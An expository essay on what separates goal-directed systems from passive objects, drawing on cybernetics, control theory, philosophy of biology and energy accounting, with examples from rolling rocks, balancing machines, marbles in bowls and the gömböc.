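# What separates a goal-directed system from a passive object: energy, sensing, prediction and self-preservation

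## The rock, the balancing machine and the terms for comparing them

A goal-directed system tends toward a particular condition and changes its behaviour when something pushes it away from that condition. Thermostats, homing torpedoes and hunting animals are common examples. A passive object, such as a rock or a thrown ball, moves only as outside forces move it. Both obey the same laws of physics, so the difference must come from how a system's parts work together. Most of the terms for describing this difference come from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with self-correcting machines, and from cybernetics, a field of the 1940s that studied control in both animals and machines. Philosophers have since argued over whether behaving this way amounts to having a goal.

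If someone shoves a rock sideways as it rolls down a hillside, it continues along a new path, and nothing in the rock steers it back to the old one. Real rocks behave much like this. Caviezel, Ringenbach and colleagues (2021), in *The relevance of rock shape over mass*, released concrete blocks of 45 to 2,670 kg from a single tilting platform on a Swiss mountain pass and mapped 183 resting places. The releases differed only slightly, in how each block lay on the platform, yet the paths spread over 38 degrees, and the geometry of the first few impacts mostly determined which way a block went. Nobody pushed these blocks, so impacts with the uneven ground stand in for the shove here, and the early ones had a lasting effect on the path. Many of the wheel-shaped blocks did run straight once they were upright and spinning, but in the direction set by their early bounces.

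A two-wheeled balancing machine such as the Segway is a motorised platform on which a person stands. Its centre of mass sits above a pivot, as it does in a rocket standing on its nozzle or a stick on an open palm. Åström and Murray call this a balance system in their control textbook. A forward push at the top makes the machine start to tip, and the motor then drives the wheels forward until they are back under the weight. If the motor is off, the machine falls over like any other top-heavy object.

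### The basic terms

The *system* is the part of the world under study, and the *environment* is everything outside it. Whoever studies the system chooses the boundary between them. If the boundary encloses the whole balancing machine, the battery is part of the system, but if it encloses only the frame and wheels, the battery is an outside power source.

A *disturbance* is an outside influence, such as a shove, a gust or a pothole, that moves a system away from the state in question. For the machine, that state is the upright position to which it returns. The rock has no favoured path, so a shove disturbs it only relative to the course an observer had expected.

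An *equilibrium* is a state in which a system remains if left alone. Åström and Murray write the motion of a system as dx/dt = F(x), where x is the list of numbers that describes its state (for the machine, the tilt and the speed of tilting). In this notation, an equilibrium is any state xₑ with F(xₑ) = 0. A pendulum on a rigid rod has two equilibria, hanging straight down and standing straight up. They differ in how the pendulum responds to a small push. In the textbook definition, an equilibrium is stable if, for every tolerance ε, there is some distance δ such that a system starting within δ of xₑ always stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if the system also approaches xₑ over time. From here on, *stable equilibrium* has its everyday, asymptotic meaning of a resting state to which the system returns after a small push. At an *unstable equilibrium*, a small push sends the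 system further away.

The machine standing upright with its motor off is in unstable equilibrium. A rock lying in a hollow is in stable equilibrium. A ball on a level table is in neutral equilibrium, since it stays wherever a push leaves it. The rolling rock is not in equilibrium.

A *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting states from which a system ends up in the same final state or set of states. For the rock, it might be every release point on the hillside from which it comes to rest in one particular hollow. The running machine has a basin around upright, consisting of the tilts and tilting speeds from which the motor can still recover. Outside that basin, the machine ends up on its side, which is also a stable equilibrium. Calling something stable therefore means little without saying how large a push is allowed. A pencil standing on its flat end will return to upright after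 a tilt of one degree but may well fall over after a tilt of five.

*Open-loop action* does not depend on measurements taken during the action. In the control course notes *Introduction*, an open-loop controller sets its signal as a function of time, and a closed-loop controller sets it as a function of the system's output. A balancing machine that turned its wheels forward and backward on a fixed timetable would be acting in open loop and would fall at the first push the timetable had not allowed for.

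*Negative feedback* uses the measured gap between the present state and a reference state to drive action that shrinks the gap. In the balancing machine, the reference state is upright, the gap is the measured tilt, and the action is driving the wheels in the direction of the lean. If the motor wires are crossed, the same measurement drives the wheels the other way and every lean grows, which is *positive feedback*. Cziko's *The Engineering of Purpose* gives everyday examples of both. A toilet tank uses negative feedback: the float sinks with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve shuts. Positive feedback occurs when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker and picks up the sound, which is amplified again and again until it becomes a howl.

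*Regulation* means keeping a variable near a reference value despite disturbances. A control textbook from Pearson uses "regulator" for a system that holds an output steady against unknown disturbances, and "tracking" or "servo" system for one that follows a changing reference. Of the rock and the balancing machine, only the machine regulates a variable, which is its tilt.

### The 1943 classification

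The best-known attempt to classify such cases is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. It sets out a tree with four forks, meant to cover both machines and living things. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's war work on an anti-aircraft predictor, a device for forecasting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but the work led Wiener to think of purpose as reducing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

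The method is to look only at an object's inputs (outside events that change the object) and outputs (changes the object makes in its surroundings), ignoring what is inside it. "Behaviour" is any change of an entity with respect to its surroundings. Everything has behaviour by this definition, even a rock, so different kinds of behaviour need to be classified.

Behaviour is active or passive depending on where the energy in its output comes from. In active behaviour, the object itself supplies that energy. It may have taken the energy in earlier and stored it, but the input does not power the output directly. In passive behaviour, either all the output energy comes from the immediate input, as with a thrown object, or the object controls energy that stays outside it throughout, as a soaring bird does with moving air. The forum post *The Teleological Mechanism* points out that this classification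 depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. A plant looks passive if one considers the sunlight and active if one considers the sugars it has stored.

**Purposeless or purposeful.** Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. Rosenblueth and colleagues rejected the view that all machines are purposeful. People design a roulette wheel to behave without purpose. They build a clock for a purpose, but its movement is not directed toward any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

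*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) defines purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed toward a goal. It supports this definition with the example of a person who decides to drink, who chooses the purpose of bringing the glass to the mouth but does not choose the muscle contractions. The paper calls its definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless" but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful. Critics have challenged the definition on this point ever since, and *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) adds that feedback explains how a system steers toward an active target, but not how that target became active.

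**With or without feedback.** Rosenblueth and colleagues held that all purposeful behaviour needs some signal from the goal at some time. They divided such behaviour by whether signals keep arriving once it has begun. A snake striking at a frog probably can't use any signals that arrive after it aims, which makes the strike open-loop, because the strike is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. A machine that homes on a moving light corrects its course all the way. They reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this second sort, controlled by negative feedback. The term didn't imply that a future event causes a present one, since the machine responds to its present error.

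An observer can test this distinction from outside by moving the target halfway through the action. Feedback can also fail. If the light-seeking machine overshoots, it receives a stronger signal from the other side, swings back too far, and may swing wider each time until it misses the target altogether. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water toward their mouths.

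**Non-predictive or predictive.** An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving one. A cat chasing a mouse runs toward where the mouse is going to be. An animal or machine can predict only if its senses register time and at least one dimension of space. On this account, a bloodhound on a trail does not predict, because the intensity of a smell indicates only distance. Internal organisation also limits prediction, because a light sensor is no help to a machine that lacks the structure to interpret its readings.

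Predictive behaviour comes in *orders*, depending on how much must be predicted. A cat chasing a mouse predicts the mouse's path, which is first-order prediction. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target must predict the paths of both the target and the stone, which is second-order, and shooting with a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggests that a rat or a dog probably cannot manage the third or fourth order and that this may be part of what sets humans apart, but it offers no experimental evidence.

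Later writers have sometimes changed the scheme. *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (2018) turns it into a ranking of systems and adds collective adaptive systems as a seventh level. It also defines orders of prediction by the number of perceptual dimensions a system can combine, rather than the number of paths to be foreseen. Because the ranking classifies whole systems instead of behaviour, it loses the distinction between a snake's strike, which can happen without feedback, and the same snake's use of feedback a minute later to follow its prey.

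### Where the two cases fall

The rock is passive, so the classification divides it no further after the first step, although it fits the definition a little less neatly than a thrown object does. The energy of its descent comes from gravity, which does work on the rock all the way down, and can far exceed the energy of the light push that started it. If gravity counts as part of the environment, the rock is passive in the same way as the soaring bird, except that the bird steers.

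The balancing machine is active because it draws on its own battery, and purposeful in the 1943 sense because its movements restore a definite spatial relation to the ground. It also has feedback, since measurements of tilt alter what the wheels do from moment to moment. The last fork, prediction, is harder to decide. The controller in *Introduction* responds to the tilt and to how fast the tilt is changing, and that rate gives some indication of where the machine will be shortly. Whether this counts as prediction depends on how strictly one defines the word. Åström and Murray describe a similar borderline case, a good thermostat that turns the heater off slightly before the room reaches the set temperature.

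So three forks, perhaps four, separate the rock from the machine, and the tree does not show which of them matters. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that each division arbitrarily picks out one feature "deemed interesting" and leaves everything without it in a shapeless remainder. They also admitted that the criteria are of different kinds. Identifying the source of energy requires physical accounting, while purpose is a matter of interpretation and feedback depends on where signals go. They could equally have divided behaviour into linear and non-linear, or continuous and discontinuous. They chose these forks because they drew attention to prediction, restored some standing to the idea of purpose, and applied equally to machines and organisms.

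The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, another early cyberneticist, thought feedback was the distinction that mattered. Looking back in *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, he described the problem as one of signals in closed paths: "Considerations of energy were immaterial." Two examples give him some support. A wound clock has its own energy, yet if someone sets its hands back ten minutes, it stays ten minutes slow, keeping its deflection as the rock does. The float valve in a toilet tank corrects the water level using outside energy, the pressure of the mains. The 1943 tree has no place for the valve because it includes feedback only as a subdivision of active behaviour.

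A balancing machine with a working sensor still falls over if its battery is flat. A marble in a bowl has no battery or sensor and makes no predictions, yet it returns to the bottom after every push. Is energy, feedback or prediction enough on its own to separate the machine from the rock, or do the three separate them only when they occur together?

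## Why returning to a resting point is not enough for having a goal

From about 1950, a group of philosophers tried to define goal-directedness by how a system responds to disturbance. But a marble that rolls back to the bottom of its bowl meets their definition, and so does a pendulum. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls the task of finding a condition that excludes such passive objects the *equilibrium problem*.

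### Plasticity and persistence

Sommerhoff, Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel were the main figures behind the behavioural account, which they wrote about between 1950 and the late 1970s. They wanted one account of homing torpedoes, kidneys and hunting birds that used ordinary causal language and didn't mention purposes or intentions. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, points out that whether a system is goal-directed on this account doesn't depend on its history. A machine that came together by accident could still be goal-directed, and a weapon can be directed at people its designer never meant to harm.

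A system has *plasticity* with respect to an end state if it reaches that state from different starting positions or by different routes. It has *persistence* if it compensates for disturbances, within a certain range, and so stays on course. In Tugby's example, a falcon over a field shows plasticity by heading for its prey wherever it starts, and persistence by altering its flight if the prey moves or something gets in the way.

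Nagel's usual example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays close to 90 per cent. In a simplified version of the physiology, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change until the water content returns to its previous level.

The marble also has both properties. It can start anywhere on the inside of the bowl and finish at the bottom, and if someone flicks it up the side, it rolls back. A damped pendulum, which loses its swing to friction, ends up hanging straight down however the wind pushes it. Any stable equilibrium has both properties. Its basin of attraction provides the variety of starting points, and the return after a small push is enough for persistence.

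In purely causal terms, a compensating change is one that cancels the effect of a disturbance. The marble's weight does this whenever the marble is off-centre. An account on which the marble merely rolls, without compensating for anything, therefore needs a stricter definition of "compensate".

In *Intentions*, a short section of his book *The Society of Mind*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote that a ball rolling down a slope seems to try to get around the obstacles in its path, and that someone who had never heard of gravity might suppose its goal was to get down. Minsky thought the trying was only in the watcher's mind. But he also pointed out that the goal description works as physics, since the eighteenth-century physicist d'Alembert showed that one can predict the ball's behaviour exactly by treating it as a device for reducing its own energy. So a goal description can predict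 a system's behaviour correctly without settling whether the system has a goal.

Nagel refused to call marbles and pendulums goal-directed just because they return to a resting point, since nearly every process would then qualify and the term would no longer distinguish anything. Bedau adds that broken regulators also settle into a stable state. If that were enough for having a goal, a faulty thermostat that always brings the room to 35 degrees would have 35 degrees as its goal, and it would not count as faulty.

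Bedau objects to the idea that a system has a goal only if somebody cares about its end state, because no goals would then exist without people, and undiscovered organisms would have none. Caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl also doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Six attempts to keep the pendulum out

The remaining option is to add a condition that rules out marbles and pendulums as too simple. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, required the variables in a goal-directed system to be independent, meaning that, within limits, the value of one is compatible with any simultaneous values of the others. Nagel didn't make clear which variables he meant, so Bedau works through the possible readings and repairs, labeled S1 to S6.

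S1 requires at least two independent variables to govern the system. This excludes the textbook pendulum, which is governed only by gravity, but most real pendulums pass because air resistance, the length of the string and the mass of the bob all vary a little for reasons unrelated to gravity. A pendulum whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with air temperature also passes, since the temperature can't be worked out from the strength of gravity. So does a pendulum hanging from a balloon, because changes in air pressure alter its altitude and therefore the pull of gravity on the bob. But varying a pendulum's length or height at random does not give it a goal.

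In both the rubber-band and balloon pendulums, gravity alone brings the bob back, and the extra variable doesn't help. S2 therefore requires at least two independent *restoring* forces, which excludes these pendulums but not the blood, where the kidneys and the muscles provide them. Bedau's counterexample is a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism independently pull the bob toward its lowest point, so it meets S2, but adding a magnet doesn't give a pendulum a goal.

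S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, because gravity and the magnet merely happen to pull the same way. Bedau argues that S3 also excludes the blood, which it should include. The kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the concentration of water and not to each other, so they are no more coordinated than gravity and the magnet. This objection depends on a simplified physiology that Bedau took from Nagel, who took it from the physiologist Cannon. If real kidneys and muscles exchange signals, they would satisfy S3. Bedau also holds that S3 is too loose, because some complicated equilibrium systems satisfy it.

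S4 requires the variables that push a system off course to be independent of the variables that bring it back. Every pendulum considered so far fails this test. If someone pulls a bob of weight mg out to an angle θ, the force drawing it back along its arc is mg sin θ, so the displacement determines the restoring force. But goal-directed systems fail the test too, because they persist by matching the restoring changes to the disturbance. If the rate at which an animal's kidneys worked did not depend on how much it drank, its blood would not stay at 90 per cent water.

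Nagel answered this objection, which the philosopher Andrew Woodfield had pressed, with S5. It requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent, leaving aside any balance that the system itself brings about. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and swing outward as it speeds up, which cuts the supply of steam. When the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, because only the way the machine was assembled ties the two together, not a law of nature. Bedau replies that the marble passes S5 too. If the bowl is shattered or its sides are sliced off, the marble no longer returns, so the shape of the bowl was helping to bring about the balance, just as the linkage was in the engine.

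That defeats S5 as Nagel worded it, but it leaves out a difference between the two systems. The governor's arms move when the engine speeds up, and the steam valve moves when the arms do. The bowl doesn't change while the marble rolls. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, read Nagel as saying that a ball in a bowl is not goal-directed because it has no internal mechanism whose parts respond to one another. Bedau expects definitions based on internal mechanisms to have similar problems, but his bowl doesn't refute this one, because it is no longer a condition on behaviour.

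S6, the last attempt, requires that the causal connection between the deflecting and restoring variables not be simple and direct. Bedau's counterexample is a steel bob hung on a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, with the temperature set by the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is now very indirect, but the device is still a pendulum and has no goal.

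All the pendulum examples depend on the reader agreeing that the modified pendulum has no goal. Most readers probably will, but their agreement doesn't explain what the pendulum lacks. Bedau's answer is that its behaviour does no good to anyone or anything. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, remarks that participants in this debate mostly assumed they knew which phenomena were goal-directed, and tested their definitions against those cases. Someone less sure can count the marble as goal-directed and ask how far it differs from a torpedo.

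### The ball in the valley as a weak case

Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* takes this approach, though it is about "optimizing systems" rather than goal-directed ones. An optimizing system tends to move from anywhere in its basin of attraction into a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes everything involved, so on a building site it includes the builders as well as the bricks. If someone takes down a wall at night, the builders put it up again the next day.

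Some computer programs qualify. One of Flint's examples finds the square root of 2 by adjusting an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)². Each step subtracts 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2) from x, so an estimate of 1 becomes 1.004, and later steps raise it to about 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step gives 2.916, and later steps bring it back down to about 1.414. Flint takes the basin to be every number the computer can store, but the program, like the balancing machine, recovers only within limits. An estimate of 0 stays at 0, one of −1 ends up at −1.414, and one of 30 jumps to about −78 and then moves further from zero with every step.

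The ball in a valley qualifies because it reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone shoves it on the way down. Billiard balls don't qualify, since moving one of them changes where the balls come to rest. A satellite doesn't either, because a nudge puts it into a new orbit and it stays there. A bottle cap also fails to qualify, because it keeps water in a bottle but doesn't bring back a molecule that has got out.

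Whether an object reliably reaches a target depends largely on how one describes the target. The concrete blocks that researchers released on a Swiss mountain pass came to rest all over the slope. They reliably reached the target if it is "somewhere further down", but not if it is one particular resting place.

Flint grades optimizing systems on three scales. One is *robustness*, which measures how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how strong they can be, without changing where it ends up. The ball ends up in the same place despite changes to its position or speed, but if it were reshaped into a cube, it would stay where it was.

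*Separability*, which Flint calls duality, is how clearly a system divides into a part that acts and a part that is acted on. When a robot moves a vase, the two are easy to tell apart, but a growing tree has no separate part that grows the rest.

*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target without making it less robust. Changing a few memory cells makes the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no microscopic change will make the ball roll to a different spot. The tree falls in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would require changing the genes in all its cells at once.

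The difference between the ball and the robot is clearest when something blocks the way. If there is a barrier across the side of the valley, the ball rolls down to it and stops. A robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom lifts it over the barrier, and the ball carries on down. Both systems have the same starting positions and target, but the one with the robot can overcome many obstacles that gravity alone cannot. Flint therefore counts the system with the robot as more robust, on a continuous scale with the ball alone at the weak end.

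The robot also makes the system more fragile in one respect. Flipping a single bit in its memory might disable it, and reversing a sign in its program might make it carry the ball to the top of the valley. Almost no change that small would stop a ball without a robot from rolling down.

The barrier produces a real difference in behaviour that none of Bedau's six conditions captures. But the difference is one of degree and depends on the obstacle, since a fast ball will clear a low wall unaided and a clumsy robot will fail at a high one. Robustness also doesn't match what most people mean by having a goal. A tree can regrow after someone cuts it down at the trunk, and Flint knows of no machine that recovers from anything comparable. Retargetability looks more promising because it separates the robot from the marble and depends on a definite component that sets the target, although one has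 to look inside the robot to find that component.

### Guidance from outside and control from inside

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, are even more permissive and call a rock falling down a well minimally goal-directed. According to their *field theory*, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure that guides it, called a field. The field is gravity for the rock, a food gradient for a bacterium, and the polarised light of the sky for a dung beetle carrying dung away from the pile. When experimenters fitted beetles with headshields that hid the sky, the beetles could not find their way from the pile. Their nerves and legs still worked, but nothing inside them could supply the missing information about direction.

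On this theory, the rock and the beetle differ in *agency*, which is control from inside. Babcock and McShea compare two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out however hard she swims, while the other swims out to escape the noise of children. Someone watching from a cliff might see much the same path, and field theory treats both movements as goal-directed, but only the second swimmer's own wants direct her movement away from the beach.

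They say that A controls B if changes in A reliably show up as changes in B, a definition the philosopher Daniel Dennett drew from the psychologist B. F. Skinner. A rock has no significant structure of parts controlling other parts, a bacterium has some, and a beetle has a good deal. Agency generally increases with the number of levels of control.

This has the odd consequence that a bacterium swimming aimlessly where there is no food has more agency than one climbing a food gradient, because the gradient takes over some of the control. It also implies that a beetle with its eyes covered has more agency than one that can see the sky. Babcock and McShea accept both results but deny that more agency is always better, since the bacterium outside the gradient eventually starves. They also say a hurricane has some agency, because its overall rotation directs its eye and eye wall.

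The theory is hard to apply to cases like the hurricane because its definition of control is so broad that one needs a way to decide which dependencies between parts count. Babcock and McShea offer only a rough correlation between nested structure and agency, which they call heuristic. Their starting point still holds, however. The same polarised light falls on the beetle and the pebble beside it, but only the beetle moves. The external field cannot explain that difference because, as they acknowledge, whether a thing responds to a field depends on its internal mechanisms.

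### Measuring the two properties

Lee and McShea left the question of definition open and set out to measure persistence and plasticity in systems that people already agree are goal-directed. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R),

where N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the thing closer to its goal, and R is the probability that a random move would do so. Random movement scores 0, and movement that always goes the right way scores 1. Plasticity is

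Q = 1/S,

where S is the slope of the line relating the length of the path to the starting distance. If something always takes the shortest route, each extra centimetre of distance adds one centimetre of path, so S and Q are both 1. Wandering makes S larger and Q smaller.

Lee and McShea first applied the formulas to recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with a chemical attractant that grew more concentrated toward one end. The bacteria alternate straight runs with random tumbles, and the runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea divided the channel into bands and checked the direction of travel every half second. In one typical band, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went toward the attractant. With R at 0.5, that gives a persistence of 0.045. Persistence was around 0.04 in most of the channel, which means the bacteria moved toward the attractant about 52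 per cent of the time. Their plasticity was 0.71 or 0.50, depending on the point Lee and McShea counted as the finish.

The plasticity figures include only bacteria that crossed the line while the camera was following them. This favours short paths and may overstate plasticity, although Lee and McShea expect no systematic bias.

In the human test, one volunteer moved a fingertip along a grid on a metal plate to find a hidden source of heat, and repeated the search 40 times. On average, the volunteer began to feel the warmth about 10 cm from the source. Within roughly that distance, persistence was between 0.39 and 0.48. Further out it was mostly between 0.09 and 0.26, though the most distant bands held too few moves to be reliable. Persistence stayed above zero even where the volunteer felt no heat, probably because the volunteer could see the edges of the plate and turned back toward unexplored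 parts of it. The slope for path length was 5.67, which gives a plasticity of 0.18.

Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees and that persistence and plasticity are partly independent. The figures support the first conclusion well, since one volunteer's persistence rose sharply once the heat was within reach. The weaker case for independence relies on the bacteria scoring low on persistence and high on plasticity while the human did the reverse. Lee and McShea warn that the set-ups were too different for a meaningful comparison between the species. They also offer a thought experiment in which one person zigzags toward a goal in tiny steps that nearly all help, while another mostly drifts but occasionally makes a long dash straight for it.

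The same formulas give a marble in a bowl of thick syrup a perfect score, higher than the bacteria's or the human's. The marble sinks straight to the bottom without overshooting. Every move is in the right direction, so P is 1. Each path is as long as the starting distance, measured along the surface of the bowl, so Q is also 1.

One could avoid this by counting gravity among the outside forces that R is supposed to correct for. R would then be 1 as well, and the formula would divide zero by zero. But the observer has to decide whether gravity is guiding the marble or interfering with it before using the formula, which can't be used to determine this. This doesn't refute Lee and McShea, who state that their measures cannot identify a goal-directed system and who set no cut-off score.

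### From behaviour to what is inside

Disturbing a system shows whether it returns, from how far away, and past which obstacles. This test distinguishes the balancing machine from billiard balls and from a rock that keeps whatever new path a shove gives it, but it does not show which end state, if any, is the system's goal.

It is especially hard to identify a goal from behavior when the goal is never reached. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which no mouse ever comes. There is no success to observe, and a cat waiting for a bird could crouch in the same way. Asking whether the cat would catch a mouse if one appeared doesn't settle what it is waiting for either. Suppose, as Tugby does, that the cat's owner would put down some salmon just as the mouse appeared, and that the cat would turn to the salmon instead. Then the cat would not catch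 the mouse, even though it was waiting for one. Scheffler pointed out the opposite difficulty, that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, though it wasn't crouching there for cream.

Adding "unless something interferes" doesn't solve the problem. A full list of possible interferences would never end, and if interference means anything that stops the cat from catching the mouse, the claim becomes trivially true. Tugby argues that these difficulties are serious enough to justify looking for a different account, though not that a satisfactory version is impossible.

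Behaviour can also mislead us about how a system works. Okasha describes the hunting spider *Portia*, which appears to study the terrain before setting off and makes long detours around obstacles, even when this means losing sight of its prey. The spider seems to be planning, but experiments showed that it was following a simple rule, turning one way or another according to whether it could see horizontal lines. A plan could have produced the same route, so only tests designed to expose the mechanism could tell the two apart.

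Okasha concludes that attempts to define goal-directedness by behaviour have arguably failed, and he sees two alternatives. Goal-directed processes may share an internal feature, and his best candidate is an inner state that represents the end state and helps to bring it about. Otherwise, people may be projecting goals onto nature. He takes the second possibility seriously because people are prone to see purpose where there is none, and because the usual examples are so varied that knowing how a salmon finds its home stream, for instance, reveals nothing about how a tadpole turns into a frog.

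Minsky also examined internal mechanisms, using the example of Builder, a block-stacking system that rebuilds its tower whenever someone knocks it down. Builder only finds blocks and puts them on top of other blocks, so although it seems to want a tower, it is more like the rolling ball than it looks. For Minsky, a system has a goal only if it contains some description of the wanted state and a mechanism that keeps working until that state comes about. He thought it futile to ask whether a device with both "really" wants anything.

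Unlike the marble, which has no description of the bottom of the bowl, the balancing machine has something like a very simple description, a reference value for its tilt that an engineer can change. But a reference value can't move anything by itself. A robot has to do work against gravity to lift a ball over a barrier, and a ball resting against that barrier has no supply of energy to do that work.

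## What a supply of energy makes possible

A 10 kg rock on a ledge 5 m above a valley floor has a potential energy of mgh = 10 × 9.8 × 5 = 490 J. As the rock rolls down, this becomes kinetic energy, which friction and impacts then turn into heat. If all the heat stayed in the rock, it would warm by less than a tenth of a degree.

Getting the rock back to the ledge takes at least another 490 J. The rock contains far more energy than that, since cooling it by one degree would release about 8,000 J. But by the second law of thermodynamics, an object at the same temperature as its surroundings can't turn its heat into work. The part of a system's energy that can do work is its *free energy*, and the rock on the valley floor has none available for the climb. A shove that sets it moving at 2 m per second adds about 20 J, enough to raise it about 20 cm (ignoring friction and spin) before it rolls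 back.

### Passive systems in control theory

Control theory has a general version of this budget. Borja and Ortega (2026), in *Introduction to Passivity-based Control*, call a system *passive* if there is a function S of its state x, never negative, such that

S(x(t)) ≤ S(x(0)) + ∫₀ᵗ u(τ) y(τ) dτ.

Here S is the stored energy, u is the input, y is the output, and the product of u and y is the power flowing in. If someone pushes the rock, u is the force of the push and y is the rock's speed in that direction. The inequality means that the stored energy can never exceed the starting amount plus what has come in from outside. It can be less, because friction uses some up. Since S is never negative, nobody can get more energy out of a passive system than it had at the start plus whatever they put in. For the rock on the ledge, the starting amount is 490 J.

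The control-theory sense of "passive" differs from "passive behaviour" in the 1943 classification, under which the balancing machine is active. If the machine's boundary includes its battery, the machine can never deliver more energy than the battery and the moving parts hold, so it is passive in the control-theory sense.

Borja and Ortega state the standard theorem that joining two passive systems in a negative feedback loop gives another passive system. So no arrangement of weights, springs and dampers can produce energy, even with feedback between its parts.

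Passive parts can still regulate. In the design method that Borja and Ortega describe, the engineer first chooses a controller that gives the combined system its lowest stored energy at the desired state, and then adds damping so that the system loses energy until it settles there. A sprung door closer works this way. The spring gives the door its lowest stored energy when it is shut, just as the marble has its lowest energy at the bottom of the bowl. An oil-filled damper prevents slamming, and whoever opens the door supplies the energy that closes it.

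This method has a problem, known as the *dissipation obstacle*, when maintaining the desired state uses energy. Borja and Ortega's example is a capacitor with a resistor connected across it, which loses energy for as long as it holds a charge. A heated room in winter also keeps losing energy, and any finite store used to replace these losses will eventually run out. Holding a position is easier because friction takes no energy from something that isn't moving, so a spring can keep a door shut for years.

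### What a supply adds

A system with a supply of energy can do work against a gradient, such as lifting a ball over a barrier. An ordinary AA battery holds roughly 10,000 J, enough for a perfectly efficient hoist to lift the 10 kg rock back to its ledge about 20 times. The system can also maintain a state that would otherwise decay, as a heater keeps a room warm by replacing the heat it loses.

A marble in a bowl can recover from repeated disturbances indefinitely without a supply of energy, because any push that moves it off the bottom also lifts it, which provides the energy for its return. A balancing machine needs a supply because tilting it lowers the rider. If the rider has a mass of 70 kg, centred 1 m above the axle, a tilt of 5 degrees lowers that mass by about 4 mm and releases 2.6 J. Once the motor has stopped the fall, bringing the rider upright again takes 2.6 J, plus the energy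 the motor and tyres lose as heat. The machine can keep correcting tilts only as long as its battery lasts or somebody recharges it.

A supply of energy also makes *amplification* possible, in which a weak signal controls a much larger flow of energy. The arms of a Watt governor need only enough force to move a valve, but the valve controls the steam that drives the engine. In a balancing machine, a sensor signal of a few thousandths of a watt can control motors of several hundred watts. Amplification gives some support to McCulloch's remark that energy was immaterial to the problem of feedback, because the strength of the signal no longer limits the strength of the response.

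Amplification can also cause instability. *Converse passivity theorems* proves that a system stays stable when coupled to any unknown passive object if and only if the system is strictly passive, which means that it always dissipates some energy. So for any system that isn't strictly passive, there is some passive object that would make the pair unstable. A motorised robot arm that is steady in free air might start to shake when it presses on a springy surface, even though the surface has no power of its own. Similarly, a microphone near a loudspeaker howls only while the amplifier is on.

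### Righting and balancing without a motor

Some objects stay upright with no battery or motor. One example is the roly-poly toy, which has a round base with a weight in the bottom. Its centre of mass is lowest when the toy is upright, so tipping it raises the weight, and the weight brings the toy back upright as it sinks. The person who tips the toy supplies the energy for its return.

In a lecture recording from the University of Oxford, the mathematician Gábor Domokos asks whether an object can do this without added weight. He and his colleagues proved that a flat, convex disc of uniform material standing on its edge cannot. If such a disc had only one stable and one unstable resting point, the distance from its centre of mass to its edge would have a single minimum and a single maximum. A straight cut through the centre of mass could then divide the disc so that every radius on one side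 was longer than every radius on the other. The side with longer radii would be heavier, so the disc wouldn't balance along the cut. But any object balances along a line through its centre of mass, so no such disc exists.

Solid bodies are less restricted. A cylinder with its ends cut off at a slant can have a single stable resting position, along with two unstable ones and a saddle, a position that is stable in one direction and unstable in others. The Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold told Domokos that a body with fewer than four such positions might exist. Domokos and his wife examined 2,000 pebbles on a Greek beach without finding one. He and Péter Várkonyi later found a suitable shape, the *gömböc*, which has one stable position, one unstable position and no saddle. On a level table, it rolls from any other starting position to the stable one.

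Both objects need gravity and a firm, level surface to right themselves. Soft sand can stop a gömböc partway. Neither object returns to its old place on the table if someone moves it. Adding weight high up can also stop the toy from righting itself. If the toy has a mass of 200 g, centred 1 cm below the centre of its round base, sticking more than 40 g of putty to its head, 5 cm above the centre of the base, makes the upright position unstable.

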